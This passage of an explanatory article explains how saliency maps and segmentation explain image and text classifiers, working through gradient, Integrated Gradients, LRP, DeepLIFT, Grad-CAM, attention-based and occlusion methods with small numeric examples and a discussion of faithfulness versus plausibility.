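# Saliency maps and segmentation as explanations of image and text classifiers

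## What a saliency map shows

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap, with the pixels that mattered most in the strongest colour. For a sentence, the words are coloured. Researchers turned to these maps because most image and text models are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. A network returns a label such as "husky" or "pneumonia" without a reason, and a saliency map gives a partial one by showing which parts of the input the label came from.

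### From pixels and words to a heatmap

Most saliency maps explain classifiers. A classifier takes an input and gives a number to every class on a fixed list. For an image classifier the input is the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, so even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers. A text classifier takes tokens (words or pieces of words), and converts each into a list of numbers before doing anything else with it. The number that comes out for a class is its class score, also called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A final step called softmax turns the scores S into probabilities P that add up to one:

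P(class c) = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

Many methods explain a class's score rather than its probability. The probability of "husky" can rise because the image has become more husky-like, or merely because the scores of all the other classes have fallen, but only the first change raises the husky score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), the paper that gave "saliency map" its machine-learning sense, gives this reason for using the score when generating artificial images that typify a class.

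An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one input feature, such as a pixel or a token. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define an attribution method as one that takes an input with N features and a chosen class and returns N attributions. These attributions, arranged in the shape of the input, form the map. Maps usually show features that raise the class score in red and features that lower it in blue. Each map is for one chosen class, so a photograph has as many possible maps as the classifier has classes.

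Turning attributions into a picture involves further choices. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest in absolute value. A pixel that counts against "husky" can then look as bright as one that counts in favour, which is why Ancona and colleagues left this kind of map out of their comparison. In text, a token's attribution typically sets the strength of the colour behind it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that a word's length affects how important readers think it is, even though the colour shows its importance directly.

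In the study of human vision, "saliency map" has an older meaning, a map of how conspicuous each place in a scene is. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) traces the idea to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which attention moves from the most conspicuous place to the least. Its example of something conspicuous is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) implemented the idea on a computer, and vision researchers still use descendants of that system. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) compares a new model of eye movements with the Itti-Koch model, which uses contrasts of colour, intensity and orientation to predict where people look.

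A conspicuity map and a map of a classifier's attributions can look alike, but the conspicuity map is computed from the image alone. Replacing one husky classifier with another leaves it unchanged, whereas the attribution map may change completely. Researchers can also check a conspicuity map against eye-tracker recordings of human gaze, but no equivalent recording exists for checking an attribution map.

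### Two meanings of importance

The claim that a feature "mattered" is ambiguous, even for a classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose an input has two features, a and b, and the class score is 3a + b. At a = 0.1 and b = 2, the score is 2.3. Which feature mattered more?

One reasonable answer is a, because the score is more sensitive to it. Adding 0.01 to a raises the score by 0.03, while adding 0.01 to b raises it by only 0.01. Another is b, because it contributed 2 of the 2.3 points.

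| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value in this input | 0.1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity (change in score per unit of change) | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution, measured from a = 0, b = 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Contribution, measured from a = 0, b = 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both replies are correct, since we know exactly how this classifier works. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an example about investing. A person puts $100,000 into one investment that will be worth 1.05 times as much in ten years, and $1,000 into another that will be worth 10 times as much. Any extra dollar should go into the second, because it has the higher return. Yet the first produces $105,000 of the final $115,000. They call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, which is confusing because much of the field uses "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour over all inputs.

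The gradient method of 2013 measures sensitivity, while most later methods aim to measure contribution, which seems closer to what people mean when they ask why a classifier gave an answer. A contribution is always measured relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The last row of the table shows how the choice of baseline matters. With a baseline of zero, b contributes far more than a, but if b is already 2 in the baseline, it contributes nothing and a is ahead again. The usual baseline for images is all zeros, which is a black picture. This is a problem when black is itself evidence, as it would be for a classifier of black cats.

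In the linear case, once a baseline is fixed, the contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score (0.3 + 2 = 2.3 − 0). This property is called completeness. The sensitivities add up to 4, but that sum doesn't measure anything.

Real classifiers are harder to explain because their features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a minimal example, a score equal to x₁ times x₂, with both features at 1. Setting either feature to zero reduces the score to zero, so either could be given all the credit. One standard method splits the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0) and gives it all to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their baselines. Similarly, the effect of "not good" in a film review comes from the two words together. A map with one number per word cannot show this and has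 to divide the effect between them.

### Why this class, or why not that one

The choice of class raises a similar ambiguity. Someone who asks why a photograph was classified as "husky" may want to know what in it resembles a husky, or why the answer was not "Shih-tzu". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions along two axes. The first is whether the question is pointwise, concerning one class by itself, or contrastive, comparing it with an alternative. The second is whether the question concerns a single class or a group of related classes, such as dogs.

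The linear example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier also has a rival class whose score is simply b. At the same input, the rival scores 2 and the original class wins with 2.3. Measured from zero, b supplied most of the winning score. But b supplied the same amount to the rival, so only a explains why the original class beat the rival. In a photograph of a husky, four legs and a snout may act like b. They raise the score of every breed of dog, and a map for "Why husky?" could reasonably highlight them. A map for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" should leave them dark and highlight the fur.

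Elisha and colleagues used one classifier to draw three maps of the same photograph of a sports car. The first was for "sports car" alone, the second for "sports car" against "convertible", and the third for "sports car" against other cars in general. Most familiar methods produce only the first kind, a pointwise map for a single class, and a reader with a comparison in mind can't tell from the heatmap that it doesn't show that comparison. Elisha and colleagues believe that people usually have a comparison in mind. That seems likely, although they tested the maps against classifiers and did not measure what people ask.

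### Faithful and plausible

Even when the question and the meaning of importance are both settled, a map can look right and still be wrong about the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

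A saliency map of a chest X-ray can have either property without the other. Many radiographs carry a laterality marker, a small letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* swapped the markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and ran its classifiers again. Giving an image the kind of marker more common on positive images raised its predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the classifiers were using the marker.

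A map that highlights the marker is faithful to such a classifier's use of it, though a radiologist would find the map absurd. A map that highlights the lungs but not the marker would look medically sound, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the marker.

The marker is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Shortcuts can greatly improve performance in training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia and another where 1.2% did. Knowing only which system an image came from was enough to rank a positive image above a negative one about 86% of the time.

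Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody can establish a map's faithfulness by looking at it and judging whether it makes sense. A person who already knew how the model worked would not need the map, and a person who does not know can only compare it with how a human would have decided, which measures plausibility.

They also warn against inferring that a heatmap is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps have nothing to do with how it works. The heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers whose heatmaps highlight punctuation, and would make better decisions even though every heatmap was false. Showing that a map is faithful to the model therefore takes different evidence from showing that it helps the reader.

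Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A saliency map reduces a very large calculation to one number per feature and must lose information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find a counterexample to any method. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests rely on different assumptions.

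### Regions in place of pixels

A single pixel means little to a person, and changing one of an image's fifty thousand pixels often barely changes a classifier's score. Segmentation can avoid this problem by dividing the image into regions, and it has two quite different uses in explaining classifiers.

A saliency method can use segmentation to group neighbouring, similar pixels into patches called superpixels, or into larger regions, and then give each region one attribution. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe how XRAI adds up the attributions of the pixels in a region and divides by the region's area. The resulting map is easier to read than a scatter of bright dots, but it depends on where the boundaries fall. If a region contains both a dog's ear and a piece of sofa, the map cannot show which of them mattered.

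Segmentation can also be an output, such as an outline or a labelled region that a person can compare with the image. Simonyan and colleagues made outlines from their saliency maps by sampling the object's colours from the most salient 5% of pixels and the background's from the least salient 30%. A segmentation algorithm then assigned the remaining pixels by colour. Boxes drawn around the resulting outlines had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 object-finding contest. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on the locations of objects, while Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on the objects' names.

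The method includes a colour step because a saliency map may catch only the most distinctive part of an object. The finished outline shows the dog better, but it may well be a worse guide to what the classifier used, since it covers pixels that may have had little influence on the class score.

### Who reads the maps

According to *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025), techniques for explaining single outputs are used mostly by developers, for debugging. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, notice that they repeatedly highlight a hospital's marker, and change the training data. A user such as a nurse or a judge has only one map to help them accept or reject a decision. A plausible but unfaithful map may be the worst case for that user, a point Jacovi and Goldberg make about a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

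*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes of explanations, including improving a model and catching faulty reasoning in a single decision. Another is to make people more willing to adopt a system. An explanation could do this just by seeming plausible, so a supplier's reasons for showing a map may differ from a user's reasons for wanting one.

Developers also usually decide what users see, and they do not seem to be good at it. Nahar and colleagues asked 194 participants in a graduate course to write explanations for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Most could operate the software but produced explanations that nurses and patients would not have understood. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), which also concerns retinopathy predictions, 85% of participants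 explained single decisions with LIME or Anchor, two software libraries that highlight influential regions of an image, and the highlights often appeared to mean nothing to their intended users. Nahar and colleagues report that end users, when asked what they want, tend to pass over technical detail and ask what data the system uses and whether anyone independent has audited it.

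## Tracing a score back through the network

LIME and Anchor need only a classifier's outputs, so they can explain a model that runs on somebody else's server. A developer who has the model itself can take a more direct approach and trace a class score back through the network to the pixels it came from.

A neural network is a stack of layers made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In image networks that function is often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small sets of weights across the whole picture, and each set produces a grid of outputs called a feature map.

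### The plain gradient

The 2013 method of Simonyan and colleagues starts from a linear classifier, where the weight on each pixel already shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such list of weights, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its class score:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each entry of the gradient w is the rate at which the score changes as one colour value of one pixel changes. A forward pass classifies the image and records which ReLUs were on, meaning they received a positive input. A backward pass then starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen class score. It multiplies the signal by the weights at each layer of weights, and at each ReLU it passes the signal only if the ReLU was on. The numbers that reach the pixels are the gradient. Training a network uses the same procedure, so every deep-learning library can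 compute this map, and it takes only one backward pass.

The gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to changes in the input, not how much each part of the input contributes to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, but not what makes it a car.

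The gradient also fails when a score has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and returns 0, so f = 1. Because the ReLU is off, the backward signal stops there and the gradient is 0. The map would show x as irrelevant, even though x is the only input and changing it to 0 would change the output to 0. In a photograph, x might be the amount of husky-like fur. Once there is plenty of it, slightly more makes no difference to the score, so a gradient map leaves the fur dark.

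### Multiplying by the input

A simple change turns sensitivity into something closer to contribution. It multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

For a linear classifier, this gives each feature's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, the attributions also add up to the score, because doubling every input doubles the output.

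Most networks have biases, and then the sum can be badly wrong. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a single neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the output is 0 and x gets no credit. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has jumped to 1, so x gets a credit of 10.01 and the bias gets −10. A tiny change in the input therefore causes a large change in the map. Saturation also remains a problem, because multiplying a gradient of 0 by the input still gives 0.

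Multiplying the gradient by the input also copies features of the photograph into the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a sharp black-and-white edge in the picture can create a sharp edge in the map even if the gradient has none there, which makes the map look better for a reason unrelated to the classifier. A pixel whose value is 0 also always scores 0, so if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

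### Averaging out the noise

Raw gradient maps tend to show scattered specks that only roughly follow the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the specks reflect what it uses. Or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any single image means little.

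To look into the second possibility, they took a photograph and moved in small steps towards a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps:

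SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of M_c(x + noise), with fresh random noise each time

M_c is the ordinary gradient map. The noise is Gaussian, and a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values worked best. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 images. The smoothed maps were more coherent than those of the plain gradient, which makes them more plausible. But if a network does rely on scattered pixels, smoothing hides this. The fluctuating gradients give some reason to think the specks are meaningless, though Smilkov and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture.

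SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation either. In the example above, if x ranges from 0 to 2, 20% noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. A noisy copy of x = 2 has a non-zero gradient only if it falls below 1, which is two and a half standard deviations away and happens about 0.6% of the time. With 50 copies, the average gradient will usually be exactly 0. The noise can also push pixels outside the range that real images use, for example below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a new source of noise in the finished map and puts its share at up to 12.6%.

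### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gets cleaner maps by changing the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which patterns excite a given neuron in a network they had built without the usual pooling layers. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, produced no recognisable structure for that network's higher layers. The methods treat a backward signal R at a ReLU differently:

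| Method | When the ReLU passes R down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass |
| Deconvolutional network | R is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both conditions hold |

Guided backpropagation thus discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU. The resulting pictures show clear outlines of eyes and fur, but they are no longer gradients of any function, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the minus sign before the ReLU makes the signal arriving there −1. Guided backpropagation discards it, so x gets no credit whatever its value, even below 1, where the output rises with x. More generally, the rule misses evidence that raises a score by suppressing a unit that lowers it.

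When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on pictures of two objects, such as a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation was the worst at separating the evidence for each. Later experiments showed that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the learned weights of the upper layers.

### Integrated Gradients

Saturation arises because the gradient looks only at the input as it is. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, looks at the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. With a black baseline, this amounts to fading the photograph in from black and averaging the gradient over all the stages:

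attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

Here F is the output being explained. In the saturation example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, so the method attributes the full rise in output from 0 to 1 to x.

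A computer approximates the average by sampling. Four evenly spaced points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average to the exact answer here. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. If the attributions don't add up to the total that completeness requires, the calculation needs more points. A correct total doesn't show that the credit is divided correctly, since many different divisions have the same total.

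Sundararajan and colleagues justified their division with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. One is that a feature the model ignores gets zero, and another is that two features with identical roles and values get equal credit. Many curved paths from baseline to input also give complete attributions, but they argued that only the straight line always gives such pairs of features equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. They provide four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but a user still has to decide whether those axioms describe what they mean by importance.

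### What a baseline does to a picture

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets no credit, whatever the network does with it. For example, a classifier might recognise black cats on white walls by contrast alone, with a score equal to the brightness of the wall minus the brightness of the cat, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black cat on a white wall would then score 1 − 0 = 1.

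| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit to the wall | Credit to the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three maps satisfy completeness and explain the same classifier, but the cat doesn't show up in the map made with a black baseline, and the wall seems to be the whole reason for the classifier's answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is close to zero. All three baselines in the table pass that test, so it doesn't show which to use. They add that a baseline should contain no signal, because otherwise someone could use a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, and the researchers preferred black partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

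Sarpong and Commey list further options, including the average of the training images, a random training image and a blurred copy of the input. A blurred copy keeps the broad colours of the image but not its detail, so fine texture can receive credit while a large, even patch of colour receives very little. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several baselines.

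The meaning of a zero input depends on how the images were prepared. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image before training their network, so an input of zeros represented that average image rather than a black one. For such a network, gradient times input gives a value of zero to any pixel that matches the average image.

The baseline also affects what the sign of an attribution means. With a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel from black lowered the score on average. Sundararajan and colleagues used this baseline when they applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The edges of retinal lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, from which they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But if the lesions were dark, such as small haemorrhages, the interiors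 would also receive negative attributions in a network that relied on their darkness.

### Passing relevance from layer to layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces the gradient with a system of bookkeeping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as an amount of "relevance" to share out. Each neuron divides the relevance it holds among the neurons that fed it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer, much as the current flowing into a junction of an electrical circuit equals the current flowing out. The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. If neuron i has output aᵢ and feeds neuron k through the weight wᵢₖ, then

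relevance sent from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of aₕwₕₖ over all the neurons h that feed k)

A neuron's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above, and the same step repeats down to the pixels.

The fraction misbehaves when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron holds a relevance of 2 and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −6, for a total of 1. The basic rule sends down 8, 6 and −12. Researchers have devised several modified rules to calm this down:

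| Rule | Input 1 (contributed 4) | Input 2 (contributed 3) | Input 3 (contributed −6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 6 | −12 | 2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4 | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0 | 2 |

The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which shrinks every share and so loses some relevance (half of it in this example). The γ-rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before sharing the relevance. The αβ-rule shares α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Setting β = 0 removes negative evidence from the map.

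In this example, the third input is either the strongest influence on the neuron or no influence at all, depending on the rule. Practitioners often mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the last layer, with ε = 1, and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) set ε to 0.001. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust such settings, or to combine rules differently for each dataset, as the main weakness of the modified rules. Practitioners can also keep adjusting them until the heatmap looks sensible.

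DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works down layer by layer, but it distributes differences from a baseline, called the reference. It runs the network on both the input and the reference and records how much each neuron's output changes between the two. For each step, it divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, then multiplies these together across layers. The multiplier resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole change from the reference to the input.

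In the saturation example with reference 0 and input 2, the quantity 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula each contribute a multiplier of −1. The product of the three multipliers is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives 1, the same answer as Integrated Gradients but from a single backward pass. The table compares the methods at two inputs, one before the output levels off and one after.

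| Credit to x in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 0.5, output 0.5 | x = 2, output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule, biases taking their share | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, reference 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

LRP agrees with gradient times input in both columns. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the two coincide when all of a network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

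It is less clear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to choose which pixels to erase from a handwritten digit so that a network would mistake it for another digit. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network. DeepLIFT did better than both, but it used a refinement called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately.

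The refinement matters for functions such as the smaller of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for each, the output is 1. Basic DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, since it alone sets the result. RevealCancel gives each input 0.5, because the output would have stayed at 0 if either input had. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only one input, while Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either answer for this function is somewhat subjective. That seems right, because it is reasonable to ask either which input limited the output or which inputs were necessary for it.

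Their stronger objection to DeepLIFT and LRP concerns networks that compute the same thing in different ways. Consider two formulas:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, and at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 that output is 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns the inputs attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both. If attributions are supposed to describe what a model does with its inputs, two models that always behave identically should get the same ones. A defender of DeepLIFT could reply that the networks compute their outputs differently, and that a method that traces a score through the layers should reflect that difference.

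LRP gives the same two conflicting answers as DeepLIFT if its rule distributes relevance only among the inputs. If the rule also assigns relevance to the biases, LRP gives the inputs 3 and −1 in both networks and assigns the remaining −1 to the biases. The map is then consistent, but the pixel relevances no longer add up to the score.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

All these methods go down to single pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps tend to respond to recognisable things such as ears or wheels and still roughly record where they are. CAM requires a network with a simple final stage after that layer. This stage averages each feature map Aₖ over all positions, multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class, and adds the results to get the class score. CAM applies the same weights to the maps before averaging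 to show how much each position contributed to the score.

Many networks have a more complicated final stage. Grad-CAM gets round this by using gradients to work out the weights, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*:

weightₖ = average over all positions of ∂S_c/∂Aₖ
map = ReLU(sum over k of weightₖ × Aₖ)

The ReLU sets positions that count against the class to zero. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top.

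Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each a 2-by-2 grid. Map 1 responds to pointed ears and map 2 to car wheels, and the class is "husky". The gradients average 0.5 on map 1 and −0.25 on map 2.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient on map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient on map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
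| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 |

The top left gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, so it is highlighted. The top right contains some ear and some wheel, whose contributions cancel. The bottom right counts against "husky", but the ReLU sets its negative value to zero, so it looks the same as the empty bottom left.

Averaging the gradients can also mislead. Suppose the gradients on map 1 had been 0, 2, 0 and 0. Their average would still be 0.5 and the heatmap would be identical, with its bright spot at the top left. But map 1 would now affect the score through its response at the top right, and its response at the top left would have no effect. This can happen in networks with several layers after the last convolution, but not in a network built for CAM, where the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map.

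Grad-CAM heatmaps also have low resolution. By the last convolutional layer, many common networks, such as ResNet-50, have reduced a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap therefore consists of only 49 numbers, and the smooth blobs in published pictures come from interpolation between them. If a dog's eye and the buckle of its collar fall in the same block, no Grad-CAM map from that layer can show which of them mattered. Each cell's value also usually depends on an area of the photograph much larger than its own block, so the decisive pixels may lie outside the bright patch.

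*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes two well-known variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients, which helps the map cover several objects of the same class. Layer-CAM combines maps from several depths to add finer detail from earlier layers. Another variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map, which makes the result sharper but also leaves out negative signals.

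### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps of this kind. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes the standard design. The network cuts the image into equal square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, as a text model does with words. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted sum of information from all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a linear classifier uses only the class token to classify the image.

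Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still work because they need only a gradient. Nguyen and colleagues consider CAM-style methods unsuitable, but users can apply them by arranging the patch tokens in their original grid and treating them as feature maps, provided they choose the right layer. The patch tokens that leave the final layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are exactly zero, and Grad-CAM has to use tokens from an earlier point.

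Attention weights show how much the class token drew from each patch's token, but they can mislead as a saliency map because, by the later layers, a patch's token no longer describes only that patch. Suppose that in the last layer the class token takes 80% from token 1 and 20% from token 2, but one layer earlier token 1 had taken 90% of its content from patch 2, while token 2 still contained only patch 2. Then patch 1 supplied only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of what reached the class token and patch 2 supplied 92%, the reverse of what the last layer's weights suggest. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, corrects for this by multiplying the attention weights through all the layers, while accounting for the part of each token that carries over unchanged.

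Rollout doesn't depend on the class, so it produces the same map for "husky" as for "sofa". It also ignores what the tokens contain and whether that content counted for or against the answer. Chefer and colleagues' method combines the attention weights with gradients of the chosen class score, and Nguyen and colleagues present it as the more reliable successor. Jeanneret and colleagues also point to versions of LRP with added rules for attention. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays in which attention-based maps matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM did and physicians rated them higher. Both results concern plausibility, and a faithful map of a transformer that relied on a shortcut could score badly on either.

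Jeanneret and colleagues think that attention maps give only partial clues, so they redesigned the network. In their Hindered Transformer, patch tokens never exchange information, and only attention updates the class token. The final class token is therefore a sum of pieces, each from one patch in one layer. Applying the final classifier to each piece gives attributions that add up to the class score, without requiring a gradient or a choice of baseline. The attention weights still depend on all the patches together, so a patch's contribution can change when another part of the image changes. The redesign loses some accuracy, and it cannot be used to explain a vision transformer that has already been trained.

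## Removing parts of the input

Tracing gradients or relevance requires the network's weights. A developer who can reach a classifier only through somebody else's server can still hide part of the input, run the classifier again and measure how much the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods that work this way. The methods differ in what they put in place of the hidden part, which output they measure, and how they combine the results of many removals into one number per feature.

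The methods for images mostly measure the probability of a class rather than its score, because a remote classifier often returns only probabilities. However, the probability of a class can change just because the scores of other classes change.

### Sliding a patch across the image

The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), to find out whether a network was recognising an object or relying on its surroundings. It takes an image, a class, a patch size and a step size, and returns a heatmap:

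1. Run the classifier on the whole image and record the probability of the class.
2. Cover one square of the image with grey and run the classifier again.
3. Move the square by one step and repeat, until it has visited every position.
4. Colour each position by how far the probability fell.

In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the classifier's answer became "tennis ball" as long as the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the network's most active feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the answer depended most on the wheel. A part of the image can therefore activate a network strongly without having much effect on the result.

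The number of calls to the model depends on the step size. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and steps of 8 on images of 224 by 224. That gives 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 441 calls plus one for the untouched image. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would take almost 26,000 calls.

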